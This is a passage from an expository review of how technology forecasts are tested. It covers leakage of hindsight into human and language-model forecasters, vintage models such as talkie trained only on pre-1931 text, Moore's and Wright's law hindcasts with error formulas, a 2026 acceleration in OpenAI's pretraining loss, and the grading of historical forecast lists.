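| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the actual outcome removes three quarters of the squared error, but the size of the improvement depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the forecast without the leak had been 90%, the same leak would have improved the score only from 0.01 to 0.0025. Leakage therefore artificially improves scores most on surprising outcomes, which a test of foresight most needs to include.

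Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of one model, one on invented news reports that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other on the same reports with the outcomes removed. They varied the number of reports per question across 988 questions. Compared with the other copy, the copy that saw the outcomes had a Brier score that was better by about 0.01 on questions with one report, about 0.04 on those with 16, and 0.063 on those with 64. The two copies did not differ on questions with no reports. The gain was about thirteen times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth, roughly as the formula predicts, though the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest. The experiment used only one model, so its estimates of *w* may not apply to others.

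The arithmetic should hold for people as well, though nobody seems to have tested this. In the earlier example of a half-memory, a trainee moved from 30% to 50% on an event that happened. That is a pull of only 0.29, but it removes 49% of her error. If she half remembered just the productivity question, with a pull of 0.5, her average score over all eight electrification questions would improve from 0.19 to 0.15. Anyone running a test should therefore treat "it rings a bell" almost as seriously as "I know this one". The formula leaves out wrong memories, which are probably common in people and would make their scores worse.

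### Talkie and other vintage models

In principle, a vintage language model avoids the problem because its developers train it only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) announced one of the largest in April. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text ends on 31 December 1930, a date they chose because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

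Keeping later text out of the training data was difficult because a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction, and library records can give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a filter to detect anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so a forecast from it about the European economy of the 1940s would be worth very little.

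Models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of scanned pages as from human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Teaching the model to converse can also introduce modern influences, because the developers used a modern Claude model to rate its answers. After this training, the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

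A vintage model's answers about its own knowledge aren't good evidence of what was in its training data. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*, talkie's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described a 2026 of steamships and railways. Yet its developers had found knowledge of that war in the same model.

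In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more systematically. They trained TypewriterLM on English text published between 1700 and 1913, then asked it and several other vintage models about events from before and after their cutoffs. The table shows how often the versions trained to converse gave correct information about an event that wasn't already in the question.

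| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures on the right are encouraging, but they partly reflect how little the models can recall at all. TypewriterLM failed to add anything correct about four fifths of the events it was supposed to know. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running journals. The library had recorded the year each series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

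### Surprise at a sentence is not a forecast

Levine and colleagues made what they call an early attempt to study how talkie anticipates the future. They calculated the surprise of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each text and dividing it by the text's length in bytes. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

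This test is a sensible check that the cutoff has had an effect, but it doesn't measure forecasting. At one bit per byte, a 100-byte sentence has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, however likely the event it describes. The probability is so small mostly because the sentence could have been worded in many other ways, and somebody could have written about many other things. A forecast requires comparing the event with its alternatives, and the test didn't include any. An event may also be surprising just because its description contains a word such as "transistor". A forecaster in 1930 could have expected better radio components without knowing that word.

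Writing style alone can change a model's test score. *Chronologic (2026)*, a test of how well models represent the past, compared the probabilities that models assigned to candidate answers. Talkie did best in every category. Some modern models did worse than random guessing, because the answers were long enough that old-fashioned prose made the right one look improbable. When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's conversational version scored only 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, fell from 48% to 41%.

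A proper test would use a definite question with a deadline and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Zhang and Stadie obtained forecasts from their paired models this way. Both answers are short and equally old-fashioned, so style should affect the comparison much less. The organiser could then calculate Brier scores and compare them with those of a simple baseline, as with a human forecaster.

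In Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy*, historians complain that the talkie announcement claims predictive abilities without the evidence other researchers would need to reproduce the experiment. This criticism seems too harsh on the surprise test, which its makers presented as preliminary, but they did not publish any scored forecasts.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with inventions that came after talkie's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the basis of the photocopier.

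These tests measure discovery, which is a different skill from forecasting. A forecaster could give a good probability that helicopters would be in regular use by 1950 without being able to design one. An inventor who could design one might still be badly wrong about how soon people would buy it. Engineers in the 1890s understood what individual motors could do for a factory, but the productivity gains didn't come until the 1920s.

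Hassabis's test is also very sensitive to leakage, since a few paragraphs from a later physics textbook could be enough for a model to pass. The prompts might give away part of the answer too. Asking for a new theory of gravity implies that the old one needs replacing, and a modern physicist who keeps asking follow-up questions may unintentionally steer the model towards the right equations. At present, a failure wouldn't mean much either. TypewriterLM's text stops in 1913, close to the date Hassabis chose, but the model recalls so little of its own period that it is unlikely to come up with a new theory of gravity.

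### Larger models and forecasting tests since talkie

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, in summer 2026. It does not seem to have appeared, and the *Chronologic* comparison in September still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. Other projects cover more dates and languages. *Wieszcz-XIX (2026)*, published in October, presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and describes Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

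The clearest forecasting test of dated models comes from finance. He, Lv and colleagues (*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, 2025) trained a series of models with a new cutoff each year from 1999 to 2024 and used them to predict the next day's share prices from news headlines. Portfolios based on these predictions earned about as much, relative to their risk, as portfolios based on a much larger modern model that had read later text. Leakage apparently gave the modern model little advantage on this task. However, a separate statistical formula turned the text into predictions, and the predictions looked only one day ahead.

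Nobody seems to have published scores for a vintage model's forecasts of technology transitions. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from a past date only as a possible use of their model. The electrification exercise would be an obvious first test, because GPT-1900's training text ends at almost exactly the right date. An organiser could put the eight questions to it, with and without the packet of documents, and see whether it beats the baselines. A poor score would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect the model's weak reasoning rather than an unpredictable future. Talkie is more capable and would suit questions about the decades after 1930, such as how quickly refrigerators or television spread, provided someone first checked how much information about those decades it already contained.

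A formula for extrapolating prices or adoption is far easier to blind than a person or a language model, because it uses only the figures an analyst gives it, and the analyst can leave out everything after the vantage date.

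## Testing trend forecasts on the cost histories of past technologies

The most thorough tests of such formulas use costs, because researchers can find yearly costs for many products, and halving the cost means much the same for beer as for computer memory. An analyst can also run a separate hindcast from each year on record, such as one from 1970 and another from 1971.

### Two laws of falling cost

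Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law more broadly, for the idea that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = *A* exp(−*at*)

Here *t* is time, *A* is the cost at the start and *a* sets the speed. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. Under this law, cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production, *x*, doubles:

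cost = *B* *x*⁻ʷ

*B* is the cost of the first unit. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, whether it takes one year or ten.

If Wright's law holds, people learn by making more of the product, so a government that wants cheaper solar panels has a reason to buy many of them, whereas if Moore's law holds, the government can wait because costs fall with time.

### A near tie among 62 technologies

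*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four rival formulas on 62 technologies, most of them chemicals, computer hardware or sources of energy. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of unbroken data on both cost and production. The researchers fitted each formula to all the data before a chosen year, forecast the later years, and recorded the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and the actual cost.

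| Formula | What cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Much like Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
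| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Because it used two variables to explain the same decline, it could fit chance patterns that appeared in a short record and did not continue. Judging the formulas by their fit alone would not have revealed this weakness.

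For all five remaining formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon, by about 0.025 for each additional year. For example, the researchers used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error therefore grew from a factor of two for 2020 to a factor of about five for 2030.

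Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast.

Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws might tie. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, as *x* = exp(*gt*). Then *t* equals ln(*x*)/*g*, and putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = *A* exp(−*a* ln(*x*)/*g*) = *A* *x*^(−*a*/*g*)

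which is Wright's law with *w* equal to *a*/*g*. For example, if production doubles every three years and cost falls by about 10% a year, an analyst can describe the same history as a fall of 26% per doubling. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the values of *w* they measured lay close to *a*/*g*.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. If solar production began doubling every eighteen months, costs would fall twice as fast as before under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. The database contained too few cases like this to show which law is right.

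### How wrong a trend forecast should be

A forecaster also needs to know how far to trust her projection. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be and then checked the answer against the record. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of cost. Each year it changes by a constant drift, μ, plus a random shock, *n*:

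*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of *K*. Their effects last, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, every later cost starts from the higher level. An analyst who fits a trend line, as Nagy and colleagues did, assumes instead that costs return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the trend line on average, especially at short horizons.

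The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes in *y*. To forecast τ years ahead, she adds τ times this estimate to the latest value of *y*. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways.

One is that new shocks will occur. There will be τ of them, each with variance *K*², so together they contribute τ*K*². The other is that her estimate of the drift is off. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and because she multiplies the estimate by τ, it contributes τ²*K*²/*m*. The past shocks that distorted her estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions add up:

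error variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when τ equals *m*. For someone who has data on five yearly changes and forecasts more than five years ahead, a wrong trend is therefore a bigger concern than new shocks.

### The transistor, ten years ahead

The cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 a year, which is a fall of 39% a year, and *K* was 0.24. Over ten years the expected change in the logarithm is −5, so the cost should fall to about 1/148 of its starting level. If the forecaster has thirty yearly changes to learn from, the error variance is

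0.24² × (10 + 100/30) = 0.77

The standard deviation is the square root, 0.88, on a log scale, which corresponds to a factor of exp(0.88), or about 2.4. The one-standard-deviation range for the cost runs from about 1/360 to 1/62 of the starting level. With only five yearly changes, the term in brackets becomes 10 + 100/5 = 30, and the factor rises to about 3.7.

| Years ahead | Error factor, *m* = 30 | Error factor, *m* = 5 |
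|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 11 |

A short record adds almost nothing to the forecast error one year ahead, but a great deal at twenty years. The size of *K* matters just as much. For American milk it was 0.02, so a record of thirty yearly changes gives a ten-year error of only about 8%. Technologies that improved faster generally had noisier progress, though Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. Forecasts of fast-moving technologies should therefore start with wide error bars.

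These factors leave out two corrections, the first of which is for small samples. The forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same few changes, and if they come from a calm period, she will underestimate her forecast's likely error. The correction multiplies the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.07 for thirty changes and 2 for five.

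The second adjustment is for autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond model each yearly change as including a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock. They settled on a θ of 0.63, which raises the ten-year factors for the transistor from 2.4 to 3.2 and from 3.7 to 5.5.

Correcting for autocorrelation can change a forecast a lot. Using 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The same calculation without the correction gives about 1%.

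The transistor example also takes the drift and *K* from the technology's whole 38-year record, so it is not a hindcast. A real forecaster would have had to estimate both using only data from before the forecast date.

### Eight thousand hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they took every possible vantage date, estimated the drift and *K* from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 were for twenty years ahead or less. They used five changes to get as many hindcasts as possible, though they knew a longer window would give better forecasts.

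A 20% forecast error would be very large for milk but very small for transistors. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated *K*, and then by the amount they expected errors to grow by that horizon. If the theory is right, the results for all technologies and horizons should follow the same bell-shaped curve, Student's *t* distribution, and the analyst can pool them.

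The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies. Without autocorrelation, though, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 removed this difference at nearly every horizon up to twenty years, and the pooled errors then fitted the curve well.

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors in these same hindcasts. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the weighted average was only 0.25, and with that value the errors no longer fitted the curve. Still, they adjusted only one number, and a single value might easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons.

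The hindcasts also help show how much history a forecast should use. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window to sixteen cost changes, about as fast as they would if the drift never changed. If trends changed often, a short window would do better because older data would mislead. At long horizons, however, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although Farmer and Lafond could not rule out chance as the explanation for horizons of up to eleven years.

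The electrification exercise lacked this kind of evidence, and its baselines gave every projection a flat 90% or 10%. One question was whether the real price of electric power would fall by at least a third between 1902 and 1912. The price had been falling by 1.3% a year. With ten yearly changes and θ at 0.63, the probability depends on *K*. Technologies that improved this slowly typically had a *K* of about 0.03, which gives 6%. Aluminium, which got cheaper by about 2% a year, had a *K* of 0.08, which gives 28%. An organiser with yearly prices could estimate *K* directly and would have a baseline that draws on some past experience.

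### Wright's law with error bars

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did the same for Wright's law, using 51 products. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, rather than relating the levels of the two. Like Nagy and colleagues, they found that Wright's law and Moore's law performed similarly, although an earlier study by Alberth had found Wright's law far superior.

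Their formula for the error shows where the similarity comes from. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, the error variance has exactly the form given above for Moore's law. If growth changes, the second term, τ²/*m*, gets multiplied by

(average future growth)² / [(average past growth)² + variance of past growth]

If production had been growing steadily and its growth rate then doubles, the multiplier is 4. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the bracket rises from 30 to 90, and the typical error in the logarithm grows by about 70%. Planners would most like to use Wright's law for a large, sudden expansion, but that is also when the forecast is least certain, unless past growth was uneven. Uneven growth helps because it shows how cost responds when production changes. Most products in the sample had grown too smoothly to provide much of this information.

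Lafond and colleagues also assumed that the forecaster already knew future production. This assumption is common in the field and makes sense for a planner who controls how much to build, but it counts as leakage in a pastcast. A forecaster using Wright's law in 1980 would first have had to forecast how many solar panels the world would make, and her total error would have included the error in that forecast. A tie in these tests therefore probably means that Moore's law is more accurate for ordinary forecasting.

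A good fit also does not show that production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs raise production too. Lafond and colleagues deliberately left this problem aside.

### What the sample can and cannot show

The 8,212 hindcasts contain much less information than 8,212 independent tests would, because long records supply a disproportionate share of them. With a window of five changes, a series of *T* years yields (*T* − 6)(*T* − 5)/2 hindcasts. A typical technology in the sample has 15 years of data and yields 45, while the 79-year record for American milk yields 2,701, a third of the total. Only nine of the 53 technologies have records long enough for any hindcast twenty years ahead, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 hindcasts at that horizon.

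Farmer and Lafond found that their main results held when they gave each technology equal weight. Hindcasts from one series also overlap heavily, as do questions about a single transition, so they simulated thousands of artificial datasets of the same shape to estimate how often chance would produce the errors they saw. Simulation cannot make up for the shortage of long records, which matters because forecasters of transformative AI often want to look twenty years ahead.

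Another difficulty is that the 53 technologies were chosen with hindsight. The test for falling costs used each technology's full record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. The records it removed included those for crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, ten or so years of gas pipeline costs, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. An analyst forecasting partway through one of these records could not have known that it would fail the test.

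This selection may have little effect on the measured errors, because a random walk can describe a cost that doesn't fall as well as one that does. But the sample cannot show how often a technology that looks promising after five years never becomes much cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also tried dropping half the technologies at random, but that doesn't address this problem, because they drew the halves from the 53 technologies already selected.

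The sample is lopsided in other ways. It consists of technologies for which data were available, and 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals, while only four are computer hardware. The error formula cannot determine whether any of these technologies resembles AI enough to serve as a comparison case.

Units are also a problem. A kilowatt-hour is the same today as it was in 1950, but televisions have changed, and the database records the price of a set while missing most of the improvement in the picture. Farmer and Lafond think that better units would make the forecasts more accurate, which seems likely for televisions. People do not agree on what the unit is for AI, so the errors there could well be larger than in this sample.

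### Formulas against experts

Farmer and Lafond present their method as a benchmark for other forecasts, including those of experts, who for several decades underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts with formulas more systematically in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took experts' forecasts for six energy technologies, used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from earlier data, and checked both against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

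Both groups nevertheless expected too little progress for most of the six technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts were slightly too optimistic at long horizons. This suggests that a whole sector can depart from its past trend at once, perhaps because governments start to support it. The six technologies also came from one sector and were all judged in the same year, so they provide few independent cases. The result is a good reason to ask an expert why her range is narrower than the formula's, but it doesn't show that formulas beat experts in general.

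No single method is generally accepted. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and found that growth curves and time-series models remained popular, while newer hybrids that use machine learning were still unproven. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, brings together a decade of the Oxford group's work on such time-series models and ends with a list of research still to do.

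### From cost to use, and from use to effects

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) offers a tested method for forecasting the spread of any technology whose adoption follows an S-curve. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), with a 90% range of 18 to 290. The top of that range is about sixteen times the bottom, even though solar power has decades of good data. INET Oxford, where several of these researchers work, is starting a programme that will also track how quickly AI tools spread and improve.

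A forecast of adoption would come closer to what people want to know about AI than a forecast of cost, but neither predicts the technology's effect on the economy. In the electrification exercise, even a forecaster who predicted the price of power perfectly would not have learned from it that the large productivity gains would come in the 1920s.

### When a trend changes

The price of electric power also broke from its trend. It had been falling by 1.3% a year, then fell by 6.8% a year for the next decade. Under the assumptions used above, with *K* at 0.08, the 1912 price was 1.2 standard deviations below the forecast, which is an ordinary forecast error. With *K* at 0.03, it was 3.2 standard deviations below, which should almost never happen.

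Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks. They argue that breaks occur in their data, that the measured errors already include them, and that the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. This is fair as a claim about the average across 53 technologies, but it is less reassuring about any one technology, and computing may be a difficult case. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so that Moore's law is only an approximation that holds over shorter ones.

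A recent example comes from AI. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made public OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record.

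Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from February to November would have expected a fall of about 0.02, but the fall along the new trend was about 0.12. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have led her to expect a slowdown.

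The analysts placed the break after seeing the data. That is a sensible way to describe what happened, but nobody could have drawn the second line in February. The second line is also based on few points, since there are 13 models in all.

People also disagree about what the break means. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that arrived around March as the product of two years of research. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. On this view, the old trend was unusually slow and the new one partly reflects catching up, so neither is a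 good guide to the next few years.

The measurement may exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures don't allow for the change, they may understate early progress and make the first line look too flat.

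Measures other than loss give different answers about when AI progress sped up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve but stresses that loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz judges that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from that later training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A single straight line best fits the fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

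The 2026 break does not appear in ECI and MCI, two broad measures of capability. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A forecaster's trend would have continued if she had chosen ECI or MCI in 2025, but not if she had chosen loss.

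A forecaster could predict next year's loss by extending the old rate of 0.02, the new rate of 0.16, or the average over the whole period, about 0.05. Farmer and Lafond's results favour using the longest record available, which here means the average. The most recent rate would be better if OpenAI has lastingly changed how it trains its models, but 13 loss figures are too few to show whether it has.

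## Scoring the technology forecasts people actually made

People have published technology forecasts for well over a century, and many of the dates they named have passed. The great advantage of these forecasts is that the forecasters could not have known the outcomes, so nobody has to hide later events from them. Later knowledge can still distort the results, but only through the people who choose which forecasts to collect, interpret their wording, and grade them.

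### What the graders found

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself.

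The most famous list is in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of eight experts graded them, and *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. The experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. By that standard, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate, with about 80% accurate in computers and communication and below about 50% in every other field. The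 panel liked the forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and gave its worst ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Mullins, one of the team, extended the work in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to forecasts at least ten years ahead, on the economy and population as well as technology, drawing on 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. Both studies counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins's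 team could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 were right.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts for 2020, giving partial credit where due. The forecasts came from five sources, including a 1991 novel by an army intelligence officer. A forecast counted as fully true if someone in any technologically developed country had a tested working system, offered one for sale, or had one in use, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

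| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 for 2000 | Average panel rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
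| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 1990s for 2020 | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### How far the grading rules explain the differences

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. One difference is how they treat events that happen early. In 1964, experts in a study by the research organisation RAND predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, had been around since 1942, so Mullins's analysts suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. Taken literally, the forecast fails under the 30% rule because the event came far too early. It would be entirely true under Kott and Perconti's rule, which requires only that the technology exist by the deadline.

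The measured success rate also depends on the pass mark. Kott and Perconti's figures imply that 73% of their forecasts earned more than half credit, while 81% earned at least half. They also report that 89% pointed to a promising direction for research, but this is a much weaker test because a field can attract money for decades without producing a working system. The State of AI Report grades its own yearly predictions, and its score rises from 48% to 57% when partial hits get half credit.

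Albright's rule can fail a forecast that most experts think came true and pass one that only half think came true. If seven experts rate a forecast 2 and the eighth says "not yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If four rate it 1 and four say "not yet", the average is 2 and it passes. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper but doubts that it changed the overall picture much.

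A stricter grader can reach the opposite verdict on the same predictions. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions. Luu checked the same list in *futurist predictions* and got 7%.

Not every choice favoured the optimistic result, though. Where a source said that a technology might be possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote the statement as a flat prediction, which should have lowered the score if anything. Mullins excluded such statements. The rules also can't explain why Fye and colleagues found that 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded while Mullins found about 35%, because both studies used the same rule. The choice of documents is a more likely reason. In Mullins's sample, 19 of the 28 forecasts in one NASA report succeeded, but only 11 of the 61 in the RAND study did.

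### Whether accuracy falls with distance

Mullins found almost the same success rate at every horizon and concluded that forecasts were no more accurate at one horizon than at another. But the 30% rule is more lenient for distant forecasts. For a forecast made *t* years ahead, the window for success is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, which is seven years for a ten-year forecast and nineteen years for a thirty-year forecast.

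We can allow for this using Mullins's own model of a random guess, which assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A guess with a horizon of *t* years then succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. Mullins averaged this over horizons from 1 to 36 years and compared every method with the result, 21%. The comparison changes when split by horizon, because a random guess's chance of success rises from about 3% at one year to 38% at 36 years.

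| Years ahead | Forecasts that succeeded | Random guesses that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 | 36% | 31% |

At a ten-year horizon, the forecasters did nearly three times as well as guessing, but beyond twenty years they did only slightly better. The model overstates how well guessing would do because it assumes that every event eventually happens, so the forecasters' real advantage was probably larger at every horizon. Even so, the table fits Fye and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls at longer horizons better than it fits Mullins's conclusion that it doesn't.

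Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. That comparison includes only events that had happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 187 had no such date. Many of those events had presumably not happened yet, so the forecasters had expected them too soon.

### Experts, trends and computers

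The statistical test in Mullins could show only whether a forecasting method did significantly worse than random guessing, so passing it is weak evidence for Mullins's claim that all seven methods in the sample beat guessing. Expert opinion passed with a success rate of 17%, below the 21% expected from guessing. Extrapolating numerical trends did much better, with 38 successes out of 78 forecasts, where guessing would have produced about 16.

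Fye and colleagues found that expert opinion produced the highest number of predicted events that happened at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting dates. They suggested that experts seemed better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods better for predicting when. Mullins's figures don't support the claim about experts, since only about a third of the events they predicted had happened, compared with two thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, whose experts tried to predict developments such as general immunisation against viral and bacterial diseases by 2000, while many of the trend forecasts concerned urban population, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the difficulty of the subject.

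Luu disagrees with Wise about expertise because the accurate predictors Luu found knew their subjects deeply. But Luu first graded people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, found that every one had a poor record, and then added some people remembered as having been right. Knowledgeable people who were wrong would have been less likely to come to mind. Wise's result is more trustworthy on this point because it doesn't depend on remembering who succeeded.

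The studies agree most that forecasts about computers were more accurate than others. Besides Albright's 80%, Kott and Perconti found an average grade of 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technologies, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't tell why from their data. Albright's explanation is that people could already see in 1967 that computers were steadily becoming more capable and less expensive.

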